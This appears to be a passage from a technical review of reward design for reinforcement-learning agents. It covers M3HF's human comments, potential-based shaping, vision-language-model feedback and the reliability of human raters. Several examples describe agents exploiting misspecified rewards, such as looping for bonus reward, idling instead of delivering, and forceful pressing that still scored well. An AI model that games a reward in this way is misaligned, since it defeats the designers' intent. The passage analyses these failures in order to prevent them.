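A single comment gave a return of 43.1 and several gave 102.7, but the number of comments may not explain the whole difference. The single comment came at the start of training, before the person had seen what trained cooks get wrong, so the two versions differ in when the person commented as well as how often. A fairer test would give one group of cooks a single comment after the first round, and another group several comments before training began.

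This matters for interpreting the figure of 164.8, which Wang and colleagues recorded after 400 iterations. If comments come every 200 iterations, the cooks had trained on only one by then. A single comment about behaviour the person has seen may produce most of the benefit.

Later comments should still help, because fixing one failure exposes the next. While red and blue are blocking each other at the onion, the person cannot see whether the team knows what to do with a plate. Once red fetches the onion alone, the team may leave three chopped vegetables untouched on the counter, and the person can comment on that.

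Research on automated reward design suggests that the gains from additional rounds shrink quickly. In this work, language models write a reward and revise it based on training results, usually without a person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods under matched training budgets and finds diminishing returns, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights instead of adding anything new. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model and a human expert each reset an agent's reward weights over five rounds, using the same summary of its performance. With the language model, the agent improved rapidly in the early rounds.

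These results don't carry over directly to M3HF, because a person's comment can add a term for a problem that no earlier term covered. But they suggest that a limit of five comments is less of a drawback than it might seem.

### Does bad advice lose its influence?

Wang and colleagues claim that M3HF is robust to bad comments, and they offer a proof. Leaving out a small tolerance, their Proposition 4.2 is

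final return − starting return ≥ (sum of the gains in all rounds where the return rose) − δ

All returns here are measured with the environment reward, and δ is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If this were true, the gains from good comments would keep adding up, while all the bad comments together would lower the return by no more than δ.

An example shows how strict this condition is. Suppose the return starts at 100, falls to 60 after a bad comment, rises to 90 after a good one, then falls to 50 and rises to 80. The two gains add up to 60, but the return has fallen by 20 overall, so δ must be at least 80. Each further bad comment in this pattern adds another 40, so no constant is large enough unless bad comments eventually stop lowering the return.

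The proof addresses this with the claim that a bad term's weight shrinks and eventually reaches zero, leaving the previous good policy largely unchanged. But the update rule adjusts only the newest term, and only once. With the assumed values, a bad term's weight drops from 0.36 to 0.26. It would need three more reductions to reach zero, but it doesn't get them because the check moves on to the next comment.

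The bad term starts at 0.56 times the weight of the environment reward, and the check cuts this to 0.40. After that, the bad term loses weight only through decay, and the environment reward decays faster. The ratio therefore rises to 0.44 after the second comment, then to 0.49, 0.55 and 0.61. By the fifth comment, the rejected advice has more weight relative to the environment reward than when it arrived. Newer terms reduce its share of the total, but they could also be bad.

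Deleting a bad term immediately would make M3HF safer, but the inequality would still not hold. If the return falls from 100 to 60 and goes back to 100 once the term is deleted, the recovery counts as a gain of 40, although the team is no better than it was before the fall.

The proof also assumes that training on any fixed reward ends with a nearly optimal policy. This assumption fails in the kitchen, where cooks trained on the environment reward alone don't learn to make salads. M3HF uses human comments to address this failure.

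Wang and colleagues derive a bound on δ, but it is too loose to mean much. It includes the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at their discount factor of 0.99. Just after the first comment, with a weight of one third for the new term and rewards of up to 200, the bound allows a loss of about 13,000. A successful episode earns only about 224, so the bound doesn't rule out a fall from perfect teamwork to no salads at all.

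The evidence for robustness comes from an experiment that Wang and colleagues ran in kitchen B with the three-vegetable salad. The cooks received poor feedback in every round. While they were still coordinating badly, for example, the feedback claimed that they had made two salads and had "Nothing to improve". They ended up performing slightly worse than IPPO, which learns without comments.

This is weak evidence that useless comments do little harm, because there was little performance to lose. IPPO's return on this task is about 27, or a delivery in one episode out of twelve by the earlier rough conversion. False praise is also a mild kind of bad feedback, because it doesn't ask the cooks to do anything. A comment such as "keep the onion on the left side of the kitchen" would have been a harder test of the method, especially after the team had learned to make salads.

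Another way to limit the damage is to choose a form of reward that can do less harm. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses labels from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. It turns the labels into potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in a state's score. On tasks where the labels were no more accurate than chance, agents still did slightly better than with the sparse reward alone. The tasks and feedback differ from those in the kitchen, so the comparison is only suggestive.

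### The check depends on the environment reward

M3HF uses the environment reward as the first term in every cook's pool and to measure whether a comment helped. It can't make that measurement without an environment reward, so the method can supplement that reward but not replace it.

Like any method that checks a new reward term against task performance, M3HF penalizes good advice, such as keeping the middle of the kitchen clear, if following it delays a salad slightly. The problem is worse in M3HF because it lowers the new term's weight by a fixed step, so a tiny loss in performance reduces the weight as much as a very large one.

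Other methods judge each change by watching the result. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoVLR, a method for simulated bodies with hundreds of muscles. MoVLR has no environment reward to check against. In each round, a vision-language model compares a video of the latest movement with a video of the best one so far. MoVLR keeps the new reward only if its movement fits the description better. Otherwise, it returns to the best reward so far and tries another change. It repeats the judgments to reduce the effect of inconsistent answers.

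This is stricter than M3HF, because a rejected reward disappears completely. It is also practical only when rounds are short. MoVLR plans its movements instead of training a policy, so a round takes about ten minutes. A run can have up to 15 rounds, though 5 to 10 are often enough. But the method depends on the vision-language model's judgment. If the model prefers the worse of two movements, nothing else can correct the mistake until a later comparison.

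### A vision-language model in place of the person

Wang and colleagues tried using a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), to write the comments. They gave it the same videos that a person would have seen, at one frame per second. They asked for specific suggestions that the cooks could apply immediately and told it to avoid vague advice. Gemini still produced comments like "improve coordination", which no template can express. For the same video, a person had pointed out that the cooks were using the wrong vegetables and needed to cut and mix them before serving. Training on Gemini's comments helped little, though they expected better models to do better.

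Newer models have helped, and so has changing the question they are asked. *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated surgical tasks that reward only success. An attempt that lifts a needle and then drops it gets no more reward than one that never touches it. A single score from a vision-language model could distinguish the two attempts, but it would not show which part of the better one deserved credit.

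They therefore asked GPT-5.4 to identify the furthest phase the robot reached in each recorded attempt and when it first got there. For picking up a needle, the phases are failure, approach, contact or grasp, lift and stable success. GPT-5.4 saw seven images with time labels and could also report its confidence. A fixed program discarded low-confidence answers and turned the rest into extra reward around the time the robot reached the phase. A lift, for example, earned 0.55 in total, spread over the steps within ten of the estimated moment. The program also made the learning algorithm sample and imitate those steps more often.

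Liuchen and colleagues then compared this with asking GPT-5.4 for a single score, keeping the images, the recorded attempts and the learning algorithm the same. Across five tasks with eight training runs each, success averaged 76.8% with the score and 84.2% with the phase and time of arrival. More than half of the gain came from one task, inserting a shunt, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On the other four, it rose by 3 to 6 percentage points.

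The gain didn't require very accurate answers. GPT-5.4 named the exact phase in only 33% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task, though it was within one phase in 73% to 91%. Its estimates of the arrival time were off by 8 to 25 steps on average, in episodes of 75 to 220 steps. In a separate set of runs, agents that learned from perfect phase labels did better, with 88.6% success compared with 75.2% for agents that learned from GPT-5.4's labels.

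The approach also worked on a real robot that had to pick up a block. After training with the phase labels, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 when a model scored every frame and 6 of 20 when the credit was spread evenly over the attempt. The differences are large, but they come from only 20 trials per method on one task.

GPT-5.4's task here was easier than a commenter's. A person had already listed the phases in order and described how to recognise each one, so the model only had to identify the right phase. It made its judgments once, before policy training began. In the kitchen, the same method could establish that the cooks had chopped all three vegetables by step 40 and never put them on a plate, but not that red should be the one to get the onion.

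A list of clearly different phases also suits these models because they can miss small visual differences. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of images from attempts at a robot task, asking which image was closer to success. The images often differed only slightly, such as by a gripper a millimetre out of place. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A much smaller model that they trained on successful and failed attempts was right 93.6% of the time. Existing methods did much better when the images were further apart in time. A general model may therefore detect that the robot hasn't picked up a plate but miss that a needle is slightly off-centre.

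*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to replacing the person who comments. Its method, RDA, used GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks, assess videos of the trained robot, and give each subtask a score and an explanation. GPT-5 then summarised the recurring failures and used them to revise the reward, over five rounds. In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package gently to a target, and GPT-5 identified that the robot kept throwing it, the kind of specific criticism that Gemini failed to give in the kitchen.

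On four such humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions better than those of Eureka, an earlier method whose language model receives only numbers from training. The two methods succeeded about equally often. However, GPT-4.1 scored how well the policies followed instructions, so one vision-language model was evaluating policies produced with the help of another.

Nobody appears to have repeated the kitchen experiment with a 2026 model. RDA suggests that the comments would be more specific, but RDA involves only one robot, while a commenter in the kitchen has to work out which of three cooks caused a problem.

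A better model won't help if the video lacks the information needed to judge the robot. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched robots trained with several methods, including RDA, and rated whether the robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the benchmark's scores on simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but the correlation was only 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. The researchers suggest giving the model measurements such as speed along with the video.

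They also found that a benchmark's score can miss important aspects of a robot's behavior. One robot meant to scratch a patient's arm scored well on the task's own reward, even though at one point it pressed with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Any comment that led to this would have passed a check like M3HF's, because the return went up.

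## When an added reward changes what the agent learns

Suppose a person comments that the cooks should chop the lettuce early, and a language model turns this into a term that pays the team 1 for every time step in which the kitchen contains chopped lettuce. (M3HF's templates allow such a term.) The environment reward has a weight of 0.4 and the new term a weight of 0.6. Delivering the salad pays 200 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. Ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards:

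- A team that chops the lettuce at step 20 and delivers at step 50 earns 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 30 = 98.
- A team that chops the lettuce at step 20 and never delivers earns 0.6 × 180 = 108.

The comment was sensible and the formula matches it, but the idle team still scores higher. The highest-scoring policy is to finish the salad and deliver it at the last step, which scores 188.

Discounting can hide the problem. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.6 per step is worth at most 0.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 60, however long it continues, while delivery is worth 80. The team that delivers at step 50 now gets about 61 and the idle team 41. But if the weights shift to 0.3 for delivery and 0.7 for the per-step reward, delivery is worth 60 and the per-step reward up to 70, so delaying delivery again gives a higher return. Each new comment shifts M3HF's weights in this direction.

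The problem is older than language models. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent received an extra reward that looked reasonable, but it learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly.

### Paying for changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. Their remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives the following shaping reward when it moves from s to s′:

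F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives added reward when the score rises and loses it when the score falls. Riding in a loop returns the bicycle to its starting score, so the agent gains no added reward overall.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

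In this telescoping sum, the potential of every state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions cannot change it. The same cancellation happens from any later state s, so shaping lowers the return of every action available in s by the same Φ(s). The best action therefore stays the best, a property called policy invariance.

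In an episode that never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero on its own if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. When an episode does end, the designer has to set the final potential to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes episodes stopped by a time limit.

In the lettuce example, let Φ be 100 whenever the kitchen contains chopped lettuce and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode. With the same weights and no discounting, the two teams now earn:

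| Event | Team that delivers at step 50 | Team that never delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Chopping the lettuce at step 20 | +60 | +60 |
| Each step after that | 0 | 0 |
| End of the episode | 80 − 60 = +20 | −60 |
| Total | 80 | 0 |

The cooks still receive an early reward for chopping, but later negative rewards cancel it out. With γ = 0.99, they receive 0.6 × (99 − 100) = −0.6 for every step the chopped lettuce sits unused, where the original term gave them 0.6.

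The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose Φ is 150 instead of 100, and the designer sets it to zero on delivery but forgets to do the same at the time limit. The team that delivers still earns 80, while the idle team keeps 0.6 × 150 = 90.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change that doesn't have this form can produce a suboptimal policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make other changes, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of safe changes for a given task. People who write comments, and language models that convert them into rewards, rarely have enough information about the environment to identify these additional changes.

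Some comments are easy to express as potentials. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. For example, using a penalty on the red cook's distance from the onion as the potential produces a shaping reward that rewards the cook for getting closer and penalizes it for moving away.

### Potentials that change between rounds

A person who comments over several rounds will want the potential to change. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the method to this case in 2012. In their version, the potential of each state is the one in force when the agent arrived there:

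F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Suppose a cook reaches a state with a potential of 40 and receives credit for 40, and a new comment then raises that state's potential to 70. If the shaping reward for the next step subtracts 70, the difference of 30 never cancels, and the shaping reward has changed the task. Devlin and Kudenko's formula avoids this by subtracting 40, the state's potential when the cook reached it.

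When comments arrive only between episodes, as in M3HF, the potential stays fixed within each episode and the ordinary formula is enough. But the agent's learned estimates of future reward still include the old potential, so the agent has to relearn them after each change. The guarantee covers the final result of learning but not how long this relearning takes.

Advice about actions is harder to convert than advice about states. "Chop now" favours one action over the others in the same state. A potential can also depend on the action, but shaping then lowers each action's return by a different amount, Φ(s, a), which the agent has to add back before comparing actions. Behboudian and colleagues showed that dynamic potential-based advice, a 2015 method that learns a potential from arbitrary advice, leaves out this correction. Its inventors believed that starting the potential at zero would guarantee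 policy invariance. On a grid of four squares, with advice to move away from the goal, an agent using this method never settled on the best policy.

Behboudian and colleagues then added the missing correction. The agent found the best policy despite the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent without advice. The potential kept changing during training, so the amount the agent added back no longer matched the amount that earlier rewards had taken away.

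Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). It leaves the reward unchanged and adds the advice directly to the agent's comparison of actions, with a weight that falls to zero. As with Knox and Stone's fading human signal, the agent's final choices therefore depend on the environment reward alone. With good advice, PIES sped up learning in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. For the four-square grid, however, they chose a slow fade for good advice and a fast one for bad advice, which requires knowing beforehand whether the advice is good.

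### Without an environment reward

If there is no environment reward, the agent's return is the sum of the shaping rewards. When the final potential is zero, this sum is −Φ(s₀) for every policy. A team that makes a perfect salad, a team that makes the wrong one and a team that stands still all get the same return, so every policy is optimal.

Potential-based shaping can therefore supplement an environment reward but cannot replace it. A human signal that defines the task cannot be potential-based, so its errors change the task. But the mistaken advice to leave out the onion, if given as a potential, only wastes some of the cooks' training time.

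Policy invariance also preserves mistakes in the environment reward. That reward doesn't include keeping the middle of the kitchen clear, so no potential can give the cooks a lasting incentive to do it.

### Rankings turned into potentials

Language models can supply the scores. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, expected the models of that time to make many mistakes, and looked for a form of reward that would limit the damage. Their method works as follows:

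1. Sample pairs of consecutive states from the simulator.
2. Describe both states in words and ask a language model whether moving from one to the other is a good transition. Repeat the question several times if the model is unreliable.
3. Fit a score for every state to the answers, using the Bradley-Terry model.
4. Train the agent with a reward equal to the new state's score minus the old state's score.

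Inconsistent answers then produce almost no reward. For a single pair, if the language model prefers the second state in a share p of its answers, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.2 when p is 90%, 0.4 when p is 60%, and 0 when the model is evenly split. Lin and colleagues prove that the scores of two states get closer as the answers become less consistent. The proof does not cover consistent mistakes, which produce a large reward for the wrong move.

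They tested four language models in small grid worlds where an agent has to reach a target. In some worlds, the agent must also find the keys to one or two locked doors. The table shows how often the models' answers ranked two states correctly, then how often the fitted scores did.

| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69%, 77% | 54%, 55% | 58%, 66% |
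| Mixtral | 76%, 89% | 65%, 74% | 60%, 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93%, 98% | 89%, 97% | 90%, 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% | 99%, 99% |

The scores are at least as accurate as the answers, presumably because errors about different pairs partly cancel. With the two stronger models, agents trained on score differences learned faster and reached higher returns than agents that received the score itself as a reward. With the two weaker models, neither kind of agent learned the tasks with locked doors.

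On three simulated robotics tasks, the performance gaps were mostly small. Score differences did better on a task where an arm reaches for a target. On a hopping robot, the direct reward did better when the weaker models supplied the rankings. Lin and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which asked about the robot's speed and led those models to favor ever faster movement.

Asking the same question repeatedly helped a lot in a simulated test. Lin and colleagues took correct rankings for the task with two locked doors and added random errors until only 60% were right. With one answer per pair, the average return was about zero, and with ten it was nearly optimal. But the errors in each answer were independent, so the majority of ten answers would be right for about 73% of pairs, counting ties as half. A real language model is likely to repeat its mistakes, so asking again should help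 less. When the researchers asked Mixtral each question five times, agents learned faster on all four tasks tested, but those didn't include the one with two locked doors.

### Where the task came from

Lin and colleagues trained these agents without the grid worlds' own reward, which seems impossible after the argument above. It is possible because their reward differs from potential-based shaping. The formula leaves out γ and doesn't set the final state's score to zero. Write σ for the score. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to σ(sₙ) − σ(s₀), so the agent earns more by ending in a state with a high score. With discounting, the total is

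(1 − γ) × [σ(s₁) + γσ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹σ(sₙ)] + γⁿσ(sₙ) − σ(s₀)

At γ = 0.99, the agent in effect receives 1% of the score of every state it enters. The term γⁿσ(sₙ) equals what the agent would receive by staying in the final state forever at that rate. If an episode never ends, rewarding score differences ranks all policies in the same order as rewarding the scores themselves. A mistake in the scores can change which policy is best under either reward.

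The two rewards do differ when episodes end. An agent rewarded with the positive scores themselves stops receiving them when it reaches the target, so it may prefer to wait nearby, like the cooks with their chopped lettuce. Score differences remove this incentive because the final score counts as if it continued. This may partly explain why they worked better in the grid worlds. They still don't guarantee policy invariance, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes that the method can learn suboptimal policies.

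Lin and colleagues also kept something like an environment reward, subtracting a constant penalty at every step in all but one of the tasks. They describe a step penalty as essential. If an episode ends at the target, that penalty alone makes the quickest route the best policy. In further tests with one locked door, they either used penalties between 1 and 1.8 or discounted the rewards over time instead, with discounts between 0.95 and 0.999 (Lin, 2025, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*). Agents trained on score differences learned with most penalties, while agents trained on the scores themselves failed to learn with many of them.

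### Invariance does not ensure faster learning

A potential that doesn't change which policy is optimal can still fail to help the agent learn. Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping with a fixed potential leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values and training without shaping. The potential thus determines where learning starts, and a bad starting point can make learning much slower.

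It also means a good potential can fail because of the Q-values the agent starts with. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25-by-25 grid, using the highest return achievable from each state as the potential, which is the best guidance a potential can give. Under this potential, the right action always earns 0 and every other action earns less. With initial Q-values of 0, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. With initial values of 1 or −1, it still hadn't learned to after 100,000 steps. At 1, every action earns less than its initial Q-value predicts, so the agent has to try all of them many times. At −1, a poor action can look better than untried ones, so the agent tends to repeat it.

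In a deep network, a designer can't easily choose the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential by a constant in all non-final states. Adding b / (γ − 1) to every potential adds b to every shaped reward. If each step gives a reward of −1, the Q-values start at 0 and γ is 0.95, the right choice is b = 1, which lowers all the potentials by 20 and cancels the −1 at each step.

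But the final states stay at zero, so the shift alone adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere. In the grid with a penalty per step, the agent learned very quickly in some training runs. In others, it got stuck moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Without this penalty, the matching shift worked well, and agents with the wrong shift failed to improve within 250,000 steps.

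The shift b also affected learning in two standard tasks with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1 and the potential was the car's speed, agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, every positive shift tested gave consistently poor results.

Discounting causes another difficulty. Suppose a cook's potential is 200 minus its distance from the onion, and the cook is five cells away. Moving one cell closer raises the potential from 195 to 196, but with γ = 0.99 the shaping reward is 0.99 × 196 − 195 = −0.96. Standing still earns −1.95 and stepping back earns −2.94, so approaching remains the best choice. But if the Q-values start at zero, the right action looks worse than any the cook hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko show that any positive, continuous potential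 penalises sufficiently small improvements in this way. (Negative potentials reward small steps in the wrong direction instead.)

The size of the potential also matters. With a potential of 150 for chopped lettuce, the cooks earn 80 − 90 = −10 when they deliver a salad. Never delivering is worse, because they lose the 90 without gaining the 80, but a team that delivers for the first time still receives a negative reward. The potential should therefore stay below the reward for reaching the goal.

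### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko applied these lessons in VLM-PBRS, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* introduced in June 2026. The agent keeps its sparse environment reward, which is 1 per step once an object has reached its goal position. Every 4,000 steps, a small vision-language model compares 20 pairs of images from the agent's experience and picks the image in each pair that is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer". A network learns from these choices to score each image, and the system maps the scores to between 0 and 0.9, just below the goal reward. Final states get a score of zero. Like PEBBLE, the system updates the rewards for stored experience whenever the network changes.

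Across five simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each, agents trained with VLM-PBRS learned faster than agents trained with the sparse reward alone. On the button-pressing task, they also learned faster than agents trained with a detailed hand-written reward. Müller and Kudenko also tested adding the scores directly to the sparse reward, following an earlier method called RL-VLM-F. This worked about as well as VLM-PBRS for opening a window and a microwave. For pressing a button, turning a burner knob and flipping a light switch, it interfered with learning, and some agents ended up with poor policies.

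The labels behind these results were often poor. The models picked the right image in 75% of comparisons for the microwave, but only 59% for the button and 55% for the window. For a drawer and a door, accuracy was just under 50%, about what always choosing the same position would give. The model used for the button, window, drawer and door tasks chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Because the system presents the images in random order, this bias favours each image equally often and mostly pushes their scores together, as an undecided model does in Lin and colleagues' method.

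To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model on the door task with a program that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate, and ran each setting 20 times. Agents learned faster as accuracy rose, with clear gains from 60% upwards. When most labels were wrong, agents did worse than the sparse baseline early on. Yet even with every label wrong, they eventually learned the task and overtook the baseline. A potential that rewards moving away from the door couldn't have guided them to it, so Müller and Kudenko suggest that it made the agents explore more.

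These tasks barely test the condition on final states, because every episode runs for a fixed 280 or 500 steps, and by then discounting has reduced a potential of 0.9 to 0.054 or less. The kitchen, where a delivery can end an episode at step 50, would be a stricter test. Müller and Kudenko also warn that a potential that changes so often may slow learning, and that a single image from a fixed camera may not show enough to judge progress.

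### Progress scores from a language model

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026), Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba ask a language model for the potential directly. The model divides a task into subgoals, such as fetching a key. Then it reads a description of the current state and estimates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal. The potential is this estimate times a constant c. Hounwanou and colleagues claim that the shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged no matter how wrong the estimates are.

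Their algorithm doesn't quite deliver this, because it calculates each shaping reward with the old subgoal at both ends of the step:

F = γΦ(s′, old subgoal) − Φ(s, old subgoal)

If the agent completes the subgoal on arriving in s′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, new subgoal) instead of Φ(s′, old subgoal), so the two scores for s′ don't cancel. With c = 1, s′ might score 0.9 for the finished subgoal and 0.1 for the next one. The agent then keeps 0.8 (before discounting) for every subgoal it completes, useful or not. It could earn more by completing enough pointless subgoals than by doing the task itself. Using the new subgoal to score s′ in both steps would fix this.

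Final states are also a problem, because the proof assumes that the agent goes on forever, so that the discounted final potential shrinks to zero. Hounwanou and colleagues check the result numerically in an environment with three states, where moving forward twice earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while staying put gives −0.1. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the best return falls from 0.90 to 0.71. With a final potential of zero, it should fall to −0.10, so their check must have left the final potential at 1.

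In their four examples, the best policy happens to stay the same. But if the final state had a potential of −5 and the others had 0, moving forward would return 0.9 × (1 − 4.5) = −3.15, which is worse than the −1 from staying put forever. The language model's estimates can't be negative, so this problem can't occur in practice. However, if the model scores a failed final state too highly, the agent could still come to prefer failing.

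Hounwanou and colleagues also list practical failure modes, including scores outside the allowed range, subgoals that the program can't recognise as complete, and frequent replanning that raises costs. The second occurred in their only training experiment, where an agent had to find a key and open a door. The language model, Qwen-2.5 with 14 billion parameters, wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again". The program checked for phrases like "pick up" and "unlock the door", so it registered no subgoals as complete across three training runs.

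The agent with the planner succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary agent. Neither figure is reliable, since the runs were short and the confidence intervals overlap. They also provide no evidence about the shaping, because Hounwanou and colleagues had set c to zero to avoid scoring the states, which would have taken about two language model calls per step and weeks of computing time.

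## How reliable human feedback is

The methods described so far treat people's judgments as evidence of what they want. That evidence is weak if two people judge the same clip differently, or if one person changes their mind about it within days. It can also mislead when everyone agrees, because people can make the same mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, but it overstates their reliability when both give one answer most of the time. Suppose two people each label 90 of 100 clips good and the other 10 bad, and their labels differ on 10 clips. They agree 90% of the time, but they would agree about 82% of the time if they assigned labels at random in the same proportions.

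Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the raters disagreed on 10% of the clips and chance would produce 18% disagreement, so alpha is about 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44. If each person had called 50 clips good and they still differed on 10, chance would produce 50% disagreement and alpha would be 0.80. A low alpha can therefore mean that the raters are careless or just that most of the clips are alike, a problem that *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) notes for yes-or-no ratings. For ratings on a scale, alpha can weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2.

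Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the two language models closest to human raters matched their ratings 79% of the time. But alpha, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.35 to 0.60 between people and models, depending on the model and on whether near misses counted as smaller disagreements.

The same formula measures one person's consistency over time, with their first and second answers to a repeated question in place of two raters.

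### Ratings and comparisons of translations

Researchers often claim that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they rate one. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this on machine translations from German into English in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They took 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared the pairs, with "no preference" as an option. A quarter of the items came up twice. The table gives alpha.

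| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, everyone included | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, ratings standardised | 0.28 | |
| Between raters, most consistent people only | 0.51 (8 of 16) | 0.39 (5 of 14) |
| Between raters, most disputed items removed | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Each rater with themselves, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Subtracting each rater's average from their ratings and dividing by the spread of those ratings removes the difference between harsh and generous raters. This standardisation has no equivalent for comparisons.

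In a well-known result, ratings had a reliability of 0.51 and comparisons 0.39. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, cite it as evidence against the common claim that comparisons are more reliable, at least for translation. They attribute the 0.39 to removing translations that raters disagreed about, but the 2018 table shows that both figures come from removing inconsistent raters. Removing disputed translations raised the reliability of comparisons only to 0.35, slightly above that of ratings after the same filtering.

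Without filtering, agreement was nearly the same for ratings and comparisons. Individual raters were more consistent when comparing, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The filter left only eight people in one group and five in the other, and its cut-off was different for each. The study is therefore good evidence that comparisons have no large advantage, but weak evidence that ratings are more reliable.

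The ratings were still useful for training. Kreutzer and colleagues found that a reward model fitted to standardised ratings estimated translation quality better than a Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons. Training a translation system on rewards from the ratings-based model raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by more than one point. An earlier attempt with 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of a shopping site had failed, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that those ratings were too unreliable.

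A newer study, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), found that professional translators agreed with each other somewhat more when they compared translations than when they judged them one at a time. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways. When they marked the errors in one translation at a time, their agreement (alpha) was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. When they picked the better of two translations, it was 0.24 for both. When they marked the errors in two translations shown together, it was 0.25 and 0.36.

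This study doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because nobody in it gave ratings from 1 to 5. Its pairs of translations were also close in quality, so they were hard to tell apart. The largest gain came when people named the errors while looking at both translations. Picking the better translation without naming errors gained at most 0.02, though Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

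### The same person, asked again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. Only 29 pairs had been rated slightly better, so 59% is compatible with guessing. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to train and test their model, which left 291 of the 821 judgments.

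In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar inconsistencies in two existing datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In one of them, PRISM, an annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help.

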